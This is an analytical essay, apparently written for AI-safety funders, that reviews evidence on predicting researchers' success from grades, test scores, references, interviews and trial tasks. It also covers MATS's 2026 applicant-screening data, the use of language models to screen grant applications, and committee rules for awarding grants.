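It is also unclear what *Q* measures. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers. In its alternative model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, which favours papers that others have already cited. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the Q-model mainly describes differences between people, not changes within a career. If scientists have spells of unusually good work, three papers from the same year might come from one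 spell.

Orion Penner and colleagues argued in 2013 that a well-known formula for predicting scientists' careers was less accurate than it looked, and that such forecasts were least accurate for young scientists. Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording had published the formula in 2012. It uses facts from scientists' CVs to forecast their h-index, which is 10 for someone who has ten papers with at least ten citations each. An h-index cannot fall, so a scientist who has 10 today will have at least 10 in five years. Some of the formula's apparent accuracy therefore comes from papers that already exist.

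A funder that has an applicant's first two papers should therefore ignore their citation counts. It will learn more by reading the papers and finding out which parts of the work the applicant did.

### Grades and test scores

Undergraduate grades predict performance in graduate school better than they predict who will finish. *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) summarises the figures from *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001). After statistical corrections, undergraduate grades correlated at 0.30 with graduate school grades, 0.35 with faculty ratings of the student, and 0.12 with finishing the degree.

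The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the standard American test for graduate school, is a worse predictor. *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, 2023) combined many studies and found that scores explained 2.25% of the variation in outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.15.

The largest recent study, *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), found even less. It covered 4,659 graduates of 80 American programmes that train doctors to do research. Brass and colleagues used machine learning to test whether grades, medical school entrance scores, the gap between college and the programme, and personal details such as age could predict who would end up in a suitable workplace or spend at least half their time on research. These factors predicted neither outcome, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths by grades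 or test scores.

Brass and colleagues had fuller records for 593 students at two universities, including the admissions committees' overall scores. These scores, based on the whole application and the interviews, did not help predict who would drop out or how many papers a student would publish. Among the 255 students who had finished all their training, even the papers from their PhDs did not predict where they worked.

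The measure of a suitable workplace was crude, however. It covered universities, government, research institutes and the drug industry, and about 80% of the graduates had such a job. Someone who runs an outstanding laboratory and someone who does routine work for a drug company both counted as successes.

Range restriction also affects these results. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* raises the same objection to several studies that found no effect of the GRE. Students admitted with poor marks have usually impressed the committee in some other way, which further weakens the link between marks and outcomes among those admitted.

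One group at Vanderbilt University avoided most of this problem because its admissions committee collected GRE scores but ignored them, and so admitted students from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) followed the 28 who finished PhDs and concluded in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* that the data ruled out even mild relationships between GRE scores and later success.

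Their own figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Students who scored 20 percentile points higher on the mathematical part published 15% more papers on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the upper end of that interval, a student at the 80th percentile would publish nearly twice as many papers as one at the 40th. A sample of 28 people is too small to distinguish an effect that large from no effect.

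Grades and test scores probably carry a little information about research ability. A transcript takes a minute to read, so funders may as well ask for one, but they should not reject someone with a good trial task or reference because of mediocre marks.

### References

Hall, O'Connell and Cook followed all 280 students who started a biomedical PhD at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010 (*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, 2017). Test scores, undergraduate grades and months of earlier research were all unrelated to how many first-author papers the students published. Former supervisors' opinions were a better predictor.

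Three referees, usually former research supervisors, rated each applicant on a scale from "exceptional" down to "below average". The 78 students with the best average ratings published 1.92 first-author papers on average, compared with 1.15 and 1.13 for the two lowest-rated groups.

Hall and colleagues tested seven parts of the application. If none of them mattered, the chance that at least one would give a result this strong by luck would be only about 4%. The admissions committees had also read these references when choosing students, which should have made the link between references and number of papers harder to see. The ratings are still a weak guide to any one person's output, because the number of papers varied more within the top group than between groups.

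Other research on references is less encouraging. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) summarises a meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, who found that letters predict results weakly and usually add little to what grades and test scores already predict. Letters did slightly improve predictions of which graduate students would finish their degrees, an outcome that may depend more on motivation. Most of the calculations combined only five or six studies.

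A recommendation letter is most informative when its writer says something they would not say about most students. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed about 6,400 letters for more than 2,200 new PhDs. Most letter writers named the kind of department that would suit the candidate, but only 12% of letters recommended the candidate to the very top departments. Such a recommendation was associated with 0.53 more papers in leading journals within three years (the average was 0.79) and a 16-percentage-point higher chance of a first job in a top-20 department (the average was 5%).

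The result for jobs is hard to interpret because employers read the letters. The result for papers is better evidence of ability, but an enthusiastic adviser may also recommend a student's work to editors, and Hirtle and Kovner could not separate the effect of such recommendations from that of ability. The letters may also have been unfair to Asian candidates, whose letters were 25 to 40% less likely than white candidates' to contain a top recommendation, even after adjustments for field, university and letter writer.

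An alignment funder can get most of the benefit of a reference letter just by asking referees where the applicant ranks among the people they have supervised at the same stage, and how many people that is. An answer like "second of about fifteen" takes the referee two minutes and is more useful than a page of praise.

### Interviews and trial tasks

The best evidence on interviews comes from ordinary hiring. For two decades, employers relied on Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 table of selection methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why many of its figures were too high.

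Schmidt and Hunter adjusted their correlations upwards to allow for range restriction. But about 80% of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job and whose employers had mostly chosen them by other methods. Range restriction is usually slight in such studies, so the adjustment was far too large. Sackett and colleagues published new estimates in 2022. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, shows how many standard deviations above the average applicant the chosen people would be if a funder took the top 10% by each method alone.

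| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value that the method exceeds in about nine settings out of ten | Average quality of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
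| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a guide they wrote beforehand. Structured interviews predict performance about twice as well as ordinary conversations. A work sample is a task from the job, such as fixing a bug or criticising an experimental design. On average, work samples predict performance a little less well than structured interviews, but their accuracy varies less between settings.

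In most jobs, an employer can often see within months whether someone is competent, whereas a researcher may spend a year on a question that turns out to be uninteresting. An afternoon's task can show whether someone reasons carefully and writes working code, but it is a less reliable test of whether they will choose good problems or keep going when an experiment fails for the fifth time.

Interviews have predicted performance less well in research training than in hiring. At North Carolina, students typically had five half-hour interviews with faculty. Among the 142 students with usable ratings, those rated higher by interviewers published no more than the others. Hall and colleagues suggested that half an hour may be too short to pick out the best of an already strong group. The interviews may still have helped to reject poor candidates, who are not in the data. Woo and colleagues add that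 graduate admissions interviews are often unstructured, and that employment research provides strong evidence for adding structure.

Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit people who will learn the job after they start. A physicist applying for a six-month grant to learn machine learning would fail a test of it. A fairer task provides the background and tests how the applicant uses it. MATS tried something like this in 2026, when about 394 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction.

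AI tools make take-home tasks harder to judge, since AI may have produced most of a good answer. Twenty minutes of questions afterwards will usually show whether the applicant understands what he submitted. If the grant would let him use AI, it makes sense to allow it in the task too and test whether he notices when the model is wrong.

### Prestige, famous co-authors and experience

Some signals predict who gets a place or a job much better than they predict research output. In Hirtle and Kovner's data, 13% of PhDs from the top ten economics and finance programmes started in a top-20 department, compared with 5% of all candidates. Woo and colleagues found a little research linking a prestigious undergraduate university to higher research productivity, but nobody has cleanly separated the university's effect from the quality of the students it admits.

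A funder that only wants to predict output should care whether a university's graduates did well because its name gave them opportunities, since an independent researcher working from home will have fewer opportunities of that kind. It doesn't need to know whether the university improved its students or just chose good ones. Prestige is also a poor way to find people other funders have missed, because those funders can see it too.

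In 2019 Weihua Li and colleagues found that junior scientists who had written a paper with one of the most-cited people in their field were more likely to become top-cited scientists themselves than peers with similar early records. The senior scientists may have spotted talent, trained their co-authors well or made their work better known. In alignment, where a few dozen senior researchers supervise many of the newcomers, a famous co-author may mainly show that the applicant got into a fellowship with a well-known supervisor.

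Selectors seem to give time spent in research more weight than they should. *Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD program acceptance* links research experience to admission. Over 70% of MD-PhD programme directors thought that the years applicants spent between college and the programme, usually in research jobs, helped predict who would finish. Brass and colleagues found that those years predicted neither finishing nor a later research career. The North Carolina study found no predictive value in months of research, and experience comes last in the hiring table above.

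These studies suggest that a funder should not prefer three years' research experience to one year without looking at what the applicant did with the time. They don't show that a complete beginner does as well as someone with a year in a laboratory, because nearly everyone in the two admissions studies had done some research.

### The Yale fellowship

The test closest to an alignment fellowship comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Yale's effective altruism student group ran an introductory fellowship that admitted about 15 people each time. The organisers interviewed applicants and scored them from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the group advised other groups to be selective too. Then the organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in were now some of their most committed members.

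*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* compares fellows' interview scores with their later involvement in the group. The organisers ranked the fellows in each of four cohorts by involvement, from becoming president down to dropping out and never returning. The rank correlations between scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The organisers withdrew their advice and decided to accept everyone above a low baseline.

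Commenters objected that the analysis covered only people who had been admitted. One pointed out that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, even though teams are right to choose tall players. The organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the two spring cohorts, so selection should have weakened those correlations less. They also knew of only about three rejected applicants who had later become involved in the group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. That doesn't show that the rejections were right, because most people joined the group through the fellowship.

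The small number of fellows is a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2020 ran from −0.67 to 0.66, and pooling all four cohorts would narrow it only to about −0.4 to 0.3. If the scores had a correlation of 0.4 with involvement among everyone interviewed, as high as the best methods in the hiring table, and the group admitted the top half, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.25, which is within both intervals. The results therefore can't distinguish a useless interview from a very good one.

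The organisers were still right to change course, because the interviews took a lot of time and the organisers had no evidence that they helped. But the result is only a weak reason to abandon interviews elsewhere, especially as the outcome measured was enthusiasm for a student group, not research.

### What to ask for when there are no papers

Several signals together predict better than one. Sackett and colleagues averaged the results for every possible combination of five common hiring methods. The average correlation with job performance was 0.47, higher than for any single method in their table. To get this benefit, a funder should score each signal separately and add the scores by a rule fixed beforehand, so that one charming interview doesn't influence how it judges the other signals.

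Personal statements are weak predictors of performance. Woo and colleagues report that they correlate at 0.13 with graduate grades and 0.09 with faculty ratings, and that they add no predictive value beyond standardised tests. Other people often edit these statements heavily, and AI can now write them. A research plan is more useful because reviewers can question the applicant about it.

The ranking below is for an applicant with no publications. In hiring, trial tasks predict performance slightly less well on average than interviews, but they rank higher here because their results vary less between settings and because interviews did poorly at North Carolina. The costs are rough estimates per applicant.

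| Rank | Signal | Cost | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial task close to the proposed work, then questions about it | Three hours of the applicant's time, preferably paid; one hour of a reviewer's | Highest, if the task doesn't require skills that the grant is meant to teach |
| 2 | Ranking by someone who has supervised the applicant's work | Ten minutes for the referee and the funder together | High when the referee has many people to compare; unavailable for some outsiders |
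| 3 | Structured interview | One hour each for two interviewers, plus a day to write the questions | Fairly high in hiring, less certain for research |
| 4 | Unpublished work, such as code or a replication of someone's experiment | Half an hour of reading | Probably similar to a trial task, but harder to tell who did the work |
| 5 | Grades and test scores | One minute | Low |
| 6 | Informal conversation | Half an hour | Low; useful mainly for clearing up questions about the plan |
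| 7 | Prestige of university or employer | None | Low for research, higher for predicting the next job |
| 8 | Personal statement | Five minutes of reading, several hours of writing | Very low |
| 9 | Years of experience | None | Close to zero once someone has done some research |

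## Screening a large pool of applicants

Two structured interviews, a trial task, a reference and a look at unpublished work take a funder about three and a half hours per applicant. That is manageable for 50 applicants, but 2,200 would take one person more than four years. A large programme therefore has to reject most applicants on much less evidence.

Pools are also growing. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose from 4,807 to 7,710 in one year, which would cut the success rate from 8.8% to about 4.8%. AI has made applications easier to write, but it can't explain the whole increase, because the council also widened eligibility from 2–7 years past the PhD to 0–10. Applications to MATS, the alignment fellowship, rose from 878 to 2,210 over three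 rounds, according to its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of applicant screening in alignment is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It lists no author, but whoever wrote it had access to MATS's internal records. Its notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system may have done some of the work. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable.

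MATS's own page for the round confirms a multi-stage process for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but doesn't mention that a language model graded applications. MATS says on its advice page that it selects 4–7% of applicants (MATS), which is consistent with 120 places for 2,200 people.

The selection had three stages:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and chose one or more research tracks. MATS had shortened the form, and most people finished it in an hour or two, according to MATS. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and suggested suitable mentors for the others.
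2. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which 1,683 people had chosen, it combined the grades into one composite score. About 600 people with the highest scores went through.
3. These applicants chose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

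The composite score ran from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Research skills counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, at 85% if it was in an adjacent area and at 60% if it was in a distant one.

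This discount can change who gets through. Suppose a physicist scores 4 for research skills, 1 for machine learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her composite is 3.1 without the discount and 2.3 with it. A machine learning student with 3 for everything except a 2 for mathematics gets 2.9, so the discount puts him ahead of her. That may be right for a twelve-week fellowship where research starts on day one. A fund that pays people to change fields should be more careful, because it would be marking applicants down for lacking the skills they need the grant to learn.

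MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested them on 480 applicants and found that weighting the five criteria equally predicted mentors' choices just as well, with an AUC of 0.675 compared with 0.674. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.71, but that figure is inflated because they were tested on the same 480 people. A funder can reasonably weight its criteria equally and spend its time defining them.

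### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across the empirical track. This means that if one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had ranked were randomly chosen, the ranked applicant would have the higher composite score 82% of the time.

Most of that accuracy comes from the cutoff, because mentors rarely ranked anyone who had not reached the last stage. On the empirical track, 791 people reached it. If they had been the 791 highest scorers and mentors had chosen among them at random, the AUC would still have been 0.79. Among those who reached the last stage, the actual AUC was 0.68, which is better than chance but far from decisive.

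| Fifth of the pool by composite score | Applicants | Reached the last stage | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 55 | 3 |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 |
| Middle | 337 | 105 | 10 |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 |
| Highest | 338 | 337 | 97 |

Mentors ranked 29% of the people they saw from the highest fifth and 5% of those from the lowest. The lowest three fifths still supplied 22 of the 147 people ranked, even though only a quarter of that group reached the last stage. The text of the analysis nevertheless puts that group's chances of being ranked at essentially zero. The text also puts the share of the top tenth that mentors ranked at 60–70%, which would be more people than they ranked in the whole top fifth.

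MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which covers 575 people in the last stage, also suggests rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile, on the grounds that nobody there had a real chance. But its table shows that mentors ranked 33 people from the bottom four tenths, a quarter of everyone they ranked in that sample. Mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the people in those four tenths, so the score did little to distinguish between people at that level. Some of the 33 probably got through by other routes, and a cutoff that left those routes open might exclude fewer people whom mentors would rank.

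MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes how some applicants who missed the normal selection still advanced. Fourteen advanced because of outstanding coding test results, and mentors ranked five of them. Another 133 advanced after a language model recommended them for particular mentors. Excluding one mentor who selects separately, mentors ranked 11% of this group, compared with 19% of everyone in the last stage.

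The same mentor had already trained 23 of the applicants. At the second stage, 14 of them were rejected by the composite score or another check, and nine passed. Mentors still ranked eight of the 14, mostly through that mentor's own process, along with five of the nine. That mentor evidently saw something in his trainees that the rubric missed, or preferred people he already knew.

Even a perfect prediction of mentors' choices would show only that the model's scores agreed with the mentors' judgment. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite score with results from a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI ran for their joint group of mentors. Among the 87 people who took the test, the correlation was just 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). The true correlation across all applicants could be a good deal higher, because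 this estimate is imprecise and the people tested had already passed several rounds of selection.

The composite also barely predicted the order in which mentors ranked their favourites. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports an average correlation of 0.15 across 25 mentors or groups of mentors, with a range from −0.60 to 0.88. MATS interprets this range as a sign that mentors look for different things, but most of the lists had ten names or fewer, so chance alone would produce about that much spread.

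MATS tried several additions to the composite, and none clearly improved its predictions (MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*). The most promising was a test that asked applicants to judge a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's among the same people, and the two scores were almost unrelated (MATS). Combining them should therefore predict better than either alone, so the test is probably worth keeping.

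Asking applicants to order several risks from AI takes minutes and helped predict which applicants mentors would rank. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers best matched a reference ordering, compared with 3.8% of the fifth whose answers matched it least, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* But the question favours applicants who share the organisers' views, so a funder that wants unfashionable ideas should not use it. Anyone who learns the expected order can also copy it. The number of courses and programmes an applicant had attended barely predicted whether mentors would rank them, with an AUC of 0.53.

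### The coding test and later performance

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined which signals predicted performance in earlier rounds, because the summer 2026 fellows had only just started when it appeared. It reports that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

| Round | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
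|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The analysis calls this robust evidence against using the test. But the ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted, partly because of their coding scores, so range restriction could explain some of the result. If a programme admits people on a single test, the correlation that remains among them is

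r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of test scores among admitted people divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the programme takes the top 10%, *u* is 0.41. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants, similar to the best methods in ordinary hiring, then shrinks to 0.18 among those admitted.

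Selecting on several signals can hide a test's value even more. Suppose the programme gives equal weight to the coding test and to other evidence that is uncorrelated with it, and that their correlations with later ratings are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Fellows admitted with mediocre coding scores must have excellent other evidence, so they tend to do well. Among the top 10% by total score, the correlation between coding scores and ratings falls to about −0.03, so the test would look useless even though it had helped to choose good fellows.

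MATS probably gave the test less than equal weight, because with equal weights the test would have predicted admission with an AUC of about 0.87, well above the figures in the table. With a lighter weight that fits those figures, a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to about 0.19 among fellows. The three correlations MATS found average −0.09 when weighted by sample size, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.05, so a true correlation of 0.4 looks unlikely. A true correlation of 0.25 is still possible, because it would appear as roughly zero among fellows.

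The coding test is probably a weaker predictor than the best hiring methods, but it could still help with a first cut. MATS still lists a coding assessment of three to five hours for some applicants to the empirical track in its winter 2027 round. That is a lot to ask of people who will mostly be rejected, so a small fund would do better to give a test this long only to its finalists.

### How much applications revealed about fellows

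MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined every measurable feature of the applications, including education, coding scores and, in the later rounds, reviewers' scores. These features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in rounds 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. The analysis summarises this as under 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.

Even so, the figures probably overstate how much the applications revealed about the fellows. Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 people, and the first seems to have used five predictors and the other two nine each. With samples that small, the same numbers of random predictors would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation by chance. Adjusting for this lowers the three results to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. Applications might predict more across the whole pool, since the calculations again include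 only people whom MATS admitted.

Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record predicted mentors' ratings and later papers fairly well, and more consistently than any other predictor.

The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in these scores. Fellows who are strong in one area may also be strong in the others. But the same pattern would appear if a mentor's general impression of a fellow influenced every score, which psychologists call a halo effect.

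MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between mentors' ratings and other reviewers' scores for the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. If half the variation in mentors' ratings came from the mentors' idiosyncrasies, every correlation with those ratings would be about 30% lower than the correlation with fellows' real performance.

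MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, even though MATS partly centralised its reviews in the last round. This is only weak evidence that the change made no difference, because mentors may grade fellows against others they have supervised, which would keep the average the same however good the fellows became.

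### Language models as screeners

A language model can score a thousand applications overnight, using the same rubric for each. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that funders need evidence of how accurate models are at scoring. Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison, since the paper cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores for 4,000 social science proposals. If a model's scores correlated at 0.16 with one reviewer's, they would correlate at 0.36 with the average score of a very large panel, compared with 0.45 for a single reviewer's scores.

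That model would assess applications slightly less well than a typical reviewer but cost far less. It could not replace several reviewers, because running it five times would mostly repeat the same mistakes. If several alignment funders screened with the same model, they might all reject an applicant it underrated.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds applied social research, had a model choose between proposals in pairs. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how more than a thousand of these comparisons produced a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first round of review. On more than 200 past applications, the AI system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the projects the organisation had eventually funded.

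This benchmark favoured the human reviewers, because their rankings had helped decide which projects reached the final round. It is therefore quite impressive that the system matched them. But the system also searched the literature, and it might have found later work by people who had won the grants. Past funding decisions also don't show which projects turned out well. The system saved only $2,800 a year, and one mistaken rejection could easily outweigh that.

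The MATS data contain one comparison with later performance. For two earlier rounds, a model read applicants' CVs and classed their skills as familiar, applied or expert. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that the number of skills in each group explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, barely more than three columns of random numbers would, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17%. The full summer 2026 rubric was more elaborate and might have done better, but MATS did not run it on the older applications.

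The model's suggestions about which mentors would suit which applicants were only a loose filter. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors almost never ranked applicants with an unfavourable recommendation, but only about 3% of favourable recommendations led to a ranking. When rankings are this rare, even random rejections would be right about 97% of the time. Most of the applicants mentors ranked had a favourable recommendation, which is a more useful result.

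The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a model more cautiously. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) explains that two human experts take a quick look at the proposals the model scores lowest. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this point only if both experts also judge it weak. All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews.

Requiring all three to agree that an application is weak gives good applications a lot of protection. If the model and each expert independently rated one good application in five as weak, fewer than one in a hundred would be rated weak by all three. In practice they will share some biases, such as one against clumsy English, so the true figure will be higher.

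Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had removed half of the applications to a British cybersecurity funding call before anyone read them. Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE lost the time it had hoped to save, whether or not the AI had chosen badly.

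Human readers can correct a model more easily if they can see how it reached each score. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system that breaks a grant application into 228 small judgements under eight criteria, each tied to evidence in the application. The paper warns that a plausible score can come from an arithmetic error or from evidence that belongs under another criterion. A small fund can use a simpler version, asking the model for one score on each of five criteria and the passage that supports it. A reader can check those in a minute or two.

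Applicants will also learn to write for the model, and AI tools for vetting science are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Having people read the same applications offers some protection, especially if funders never award a grant on the model's score alone.

### Applications that AI helped to write

MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test permits it, and warns that it may disqualify those who do (MATS's *Frequently asked questions*). Many applicants seem to have ignored the rule. MATS ran applicants' answers through a detector called Pangram, which flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) and half the answers to some questions about technical governance (MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*).

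Applicants whose text Pangram flagged as AI-written did somewhat worse. On the question that nearly everyone answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of those whose answers were flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers were rated as human. Flagged applicants also had slightly lower composite scores. Reviewers may have penalised them for using AI, or weaker applicants may have been more likely to use it.

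Detectors can be wrong about individuals. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a test in which Pangram correctly rated all 278 pieces of pre-ChatGPT student writing as human. With a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. MATS's applicants had an average of 2.4 answers checked, so at that rate about 30 honest people would have been among the 772. The test also can't show how Pangram treats someone who drafts in imperfect English and asks a model to correct it.

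Flagged text is therefore a reason to ask an applicant questions, not to reject him. The same is true of test results that look too good. On scores alone, the 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI on its research direction test would have been among the best applicants. They averaged 64.2, and the applicants MATS graded highest averaged 64.4.

AI help may also make proposals more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals to two US science agencies from two large universities, along with summaries of the projects that the agencies funded between 2021 and 2025. Коваленко (2026), in *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ*, summarises what appears to be the same research and reports that the more of a proposal AI had written, the more closely it resembled projects that had already won funding. This may simply be because people with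 conventional ideas use AI more, but a fund looking for neglected approaches should worry about any process that makes applications resemble previously funded projects.

Funders disagree about how much AI help to allow applicants. The National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, while the National Science Foundation encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. An early-career alignment fund can be more permissive. As with trial tasks, there is little point in banning a tool that applicants will probably use in their research. A ban would also favour people who break it over people who keep to it. A fund that allows AI help has to give polished prose almost no weight.

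### A procedure for a small fund

How many applicants a fund should reject early depends on the cost of a full review. If a review takes three and a half hours of staff time, costing $350, and finding a good applicant is worth $50,000 more than the grant it displaces, a review is worth the money for anyone with more than a 0.7% chance of being one. MATS's mentors ranked about 2% of applicants in the lowest three fifths of the empirical track, and 8% of those from that group who reached the last stage. Few funds have enough staff to review everyone above such a low threshold, but the low threshold is a good reason to reject only the clearly weak applicants at first.

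Suppose a fund expects 500 applications for 40 grants:

1. The fund publishes its requirements, explains how it will screen applications and says what help from AI it allows. Staff reject proposals that are plainly out of scope, but let people fix an incomplete form.
2. A language model scores every application on a few equally weighted criteria and quotes the evidence for each score. The fund uses the total only to pick out the lowest 200.
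3. Two people separately spend five minutes on each of those 200, without seeing the model's scores. The fund rejects an application if both call it clearly weak. This takes about 33 hours and might remove 150 people.
4. Two people separately spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 350, which takes about 117 hours. An application goes out only if both say no, so an unusual idea that one reader loves and the other hates stays in. A former supervisor who ranks the applicant near the top of a large group can also keep someone in.
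5. Perhaps 120 people are left. The fund gives them the trial task, reference check and interviews, at a cost of about 420 hours.

The total is about 570 hours, compared with 1,750 for giving all 500 applicants the full review.

In its first year, the fund should also pick 30 of the rejected applicants at random and give them the full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. This takes another 105 hours. If none of the 30 is good enough to fund, probably no more than about a tenth of all the rejected applicants were. If three or four are, the screen is too harsh and the fund should reconsider the other rejected applicants.

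The fund should keep the screening scores for later analysis but hide them from the people who review the remaining 120 applicants, so that those who barely passed the screening aren't at a disadvantage in the full review.

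## Committees, individual regrantors and pooled evaluators

After screening, a fund with 500 applicants has perhaps 120 finalists, money for 40 of them and several opinions about each. It needs a rule for turning those opinions into grants. A committee can combine its members' scores, or the fund can give individuals their own budgets and let each decide alone. Several funders can also share evaluators and use an algorithm to divide the costs.

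### Averages and champions

Suppose three committee members score two applications out of ten. The first gets 9, 3 and 3, and the second gets 6 from everyone. A committee that ranks by average prefers the second, which averages 6 to the first's 5. Under a champion rule, where one member's strong enthusiasm is enough, the first wins.

The Long-Term Future Fund decided on grants by averaging its managers' scores. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. One indifferent colleague who gave a 0 could therefore block an application that another manager had given the maximum score, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.

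This is a problem for a hits-based funder, because scores out of ten understate the differences that matter most. Suppose a 9 means a 10% chance of an important result, a 6 means 2% and a 3 means 0.5%. The divisive application has an average chance of 3.7%, compared with 2% for the one everybody quite likes. A committee can fix this without a champion rule by asking members to estimate the chance of success, or the value of the grant in dollars, and averaging those estimates.

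Champion rules tend to select weaker recipients, because the highest of three scores is often high by chance. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.2 and reviewers are equally well informed, choosing the top 10% by highest score instead of average score lowers recipients' average quality from 1.15 standard deviations above the applicant mean to slightly under 1.

A committee member who is enthusiastic about an applicant should prevail only if she knows something her colleagues don't. Suppose one of three members understands the topic and her scores correlate with quality at 0.6, while the other two are guessing. The average of the three scores correlates with quality at 0.35. The highest score correlates at only 0.27, because two times out of three it comes from a member who is guessing. The fund would do best to follow the member who understands the topic.

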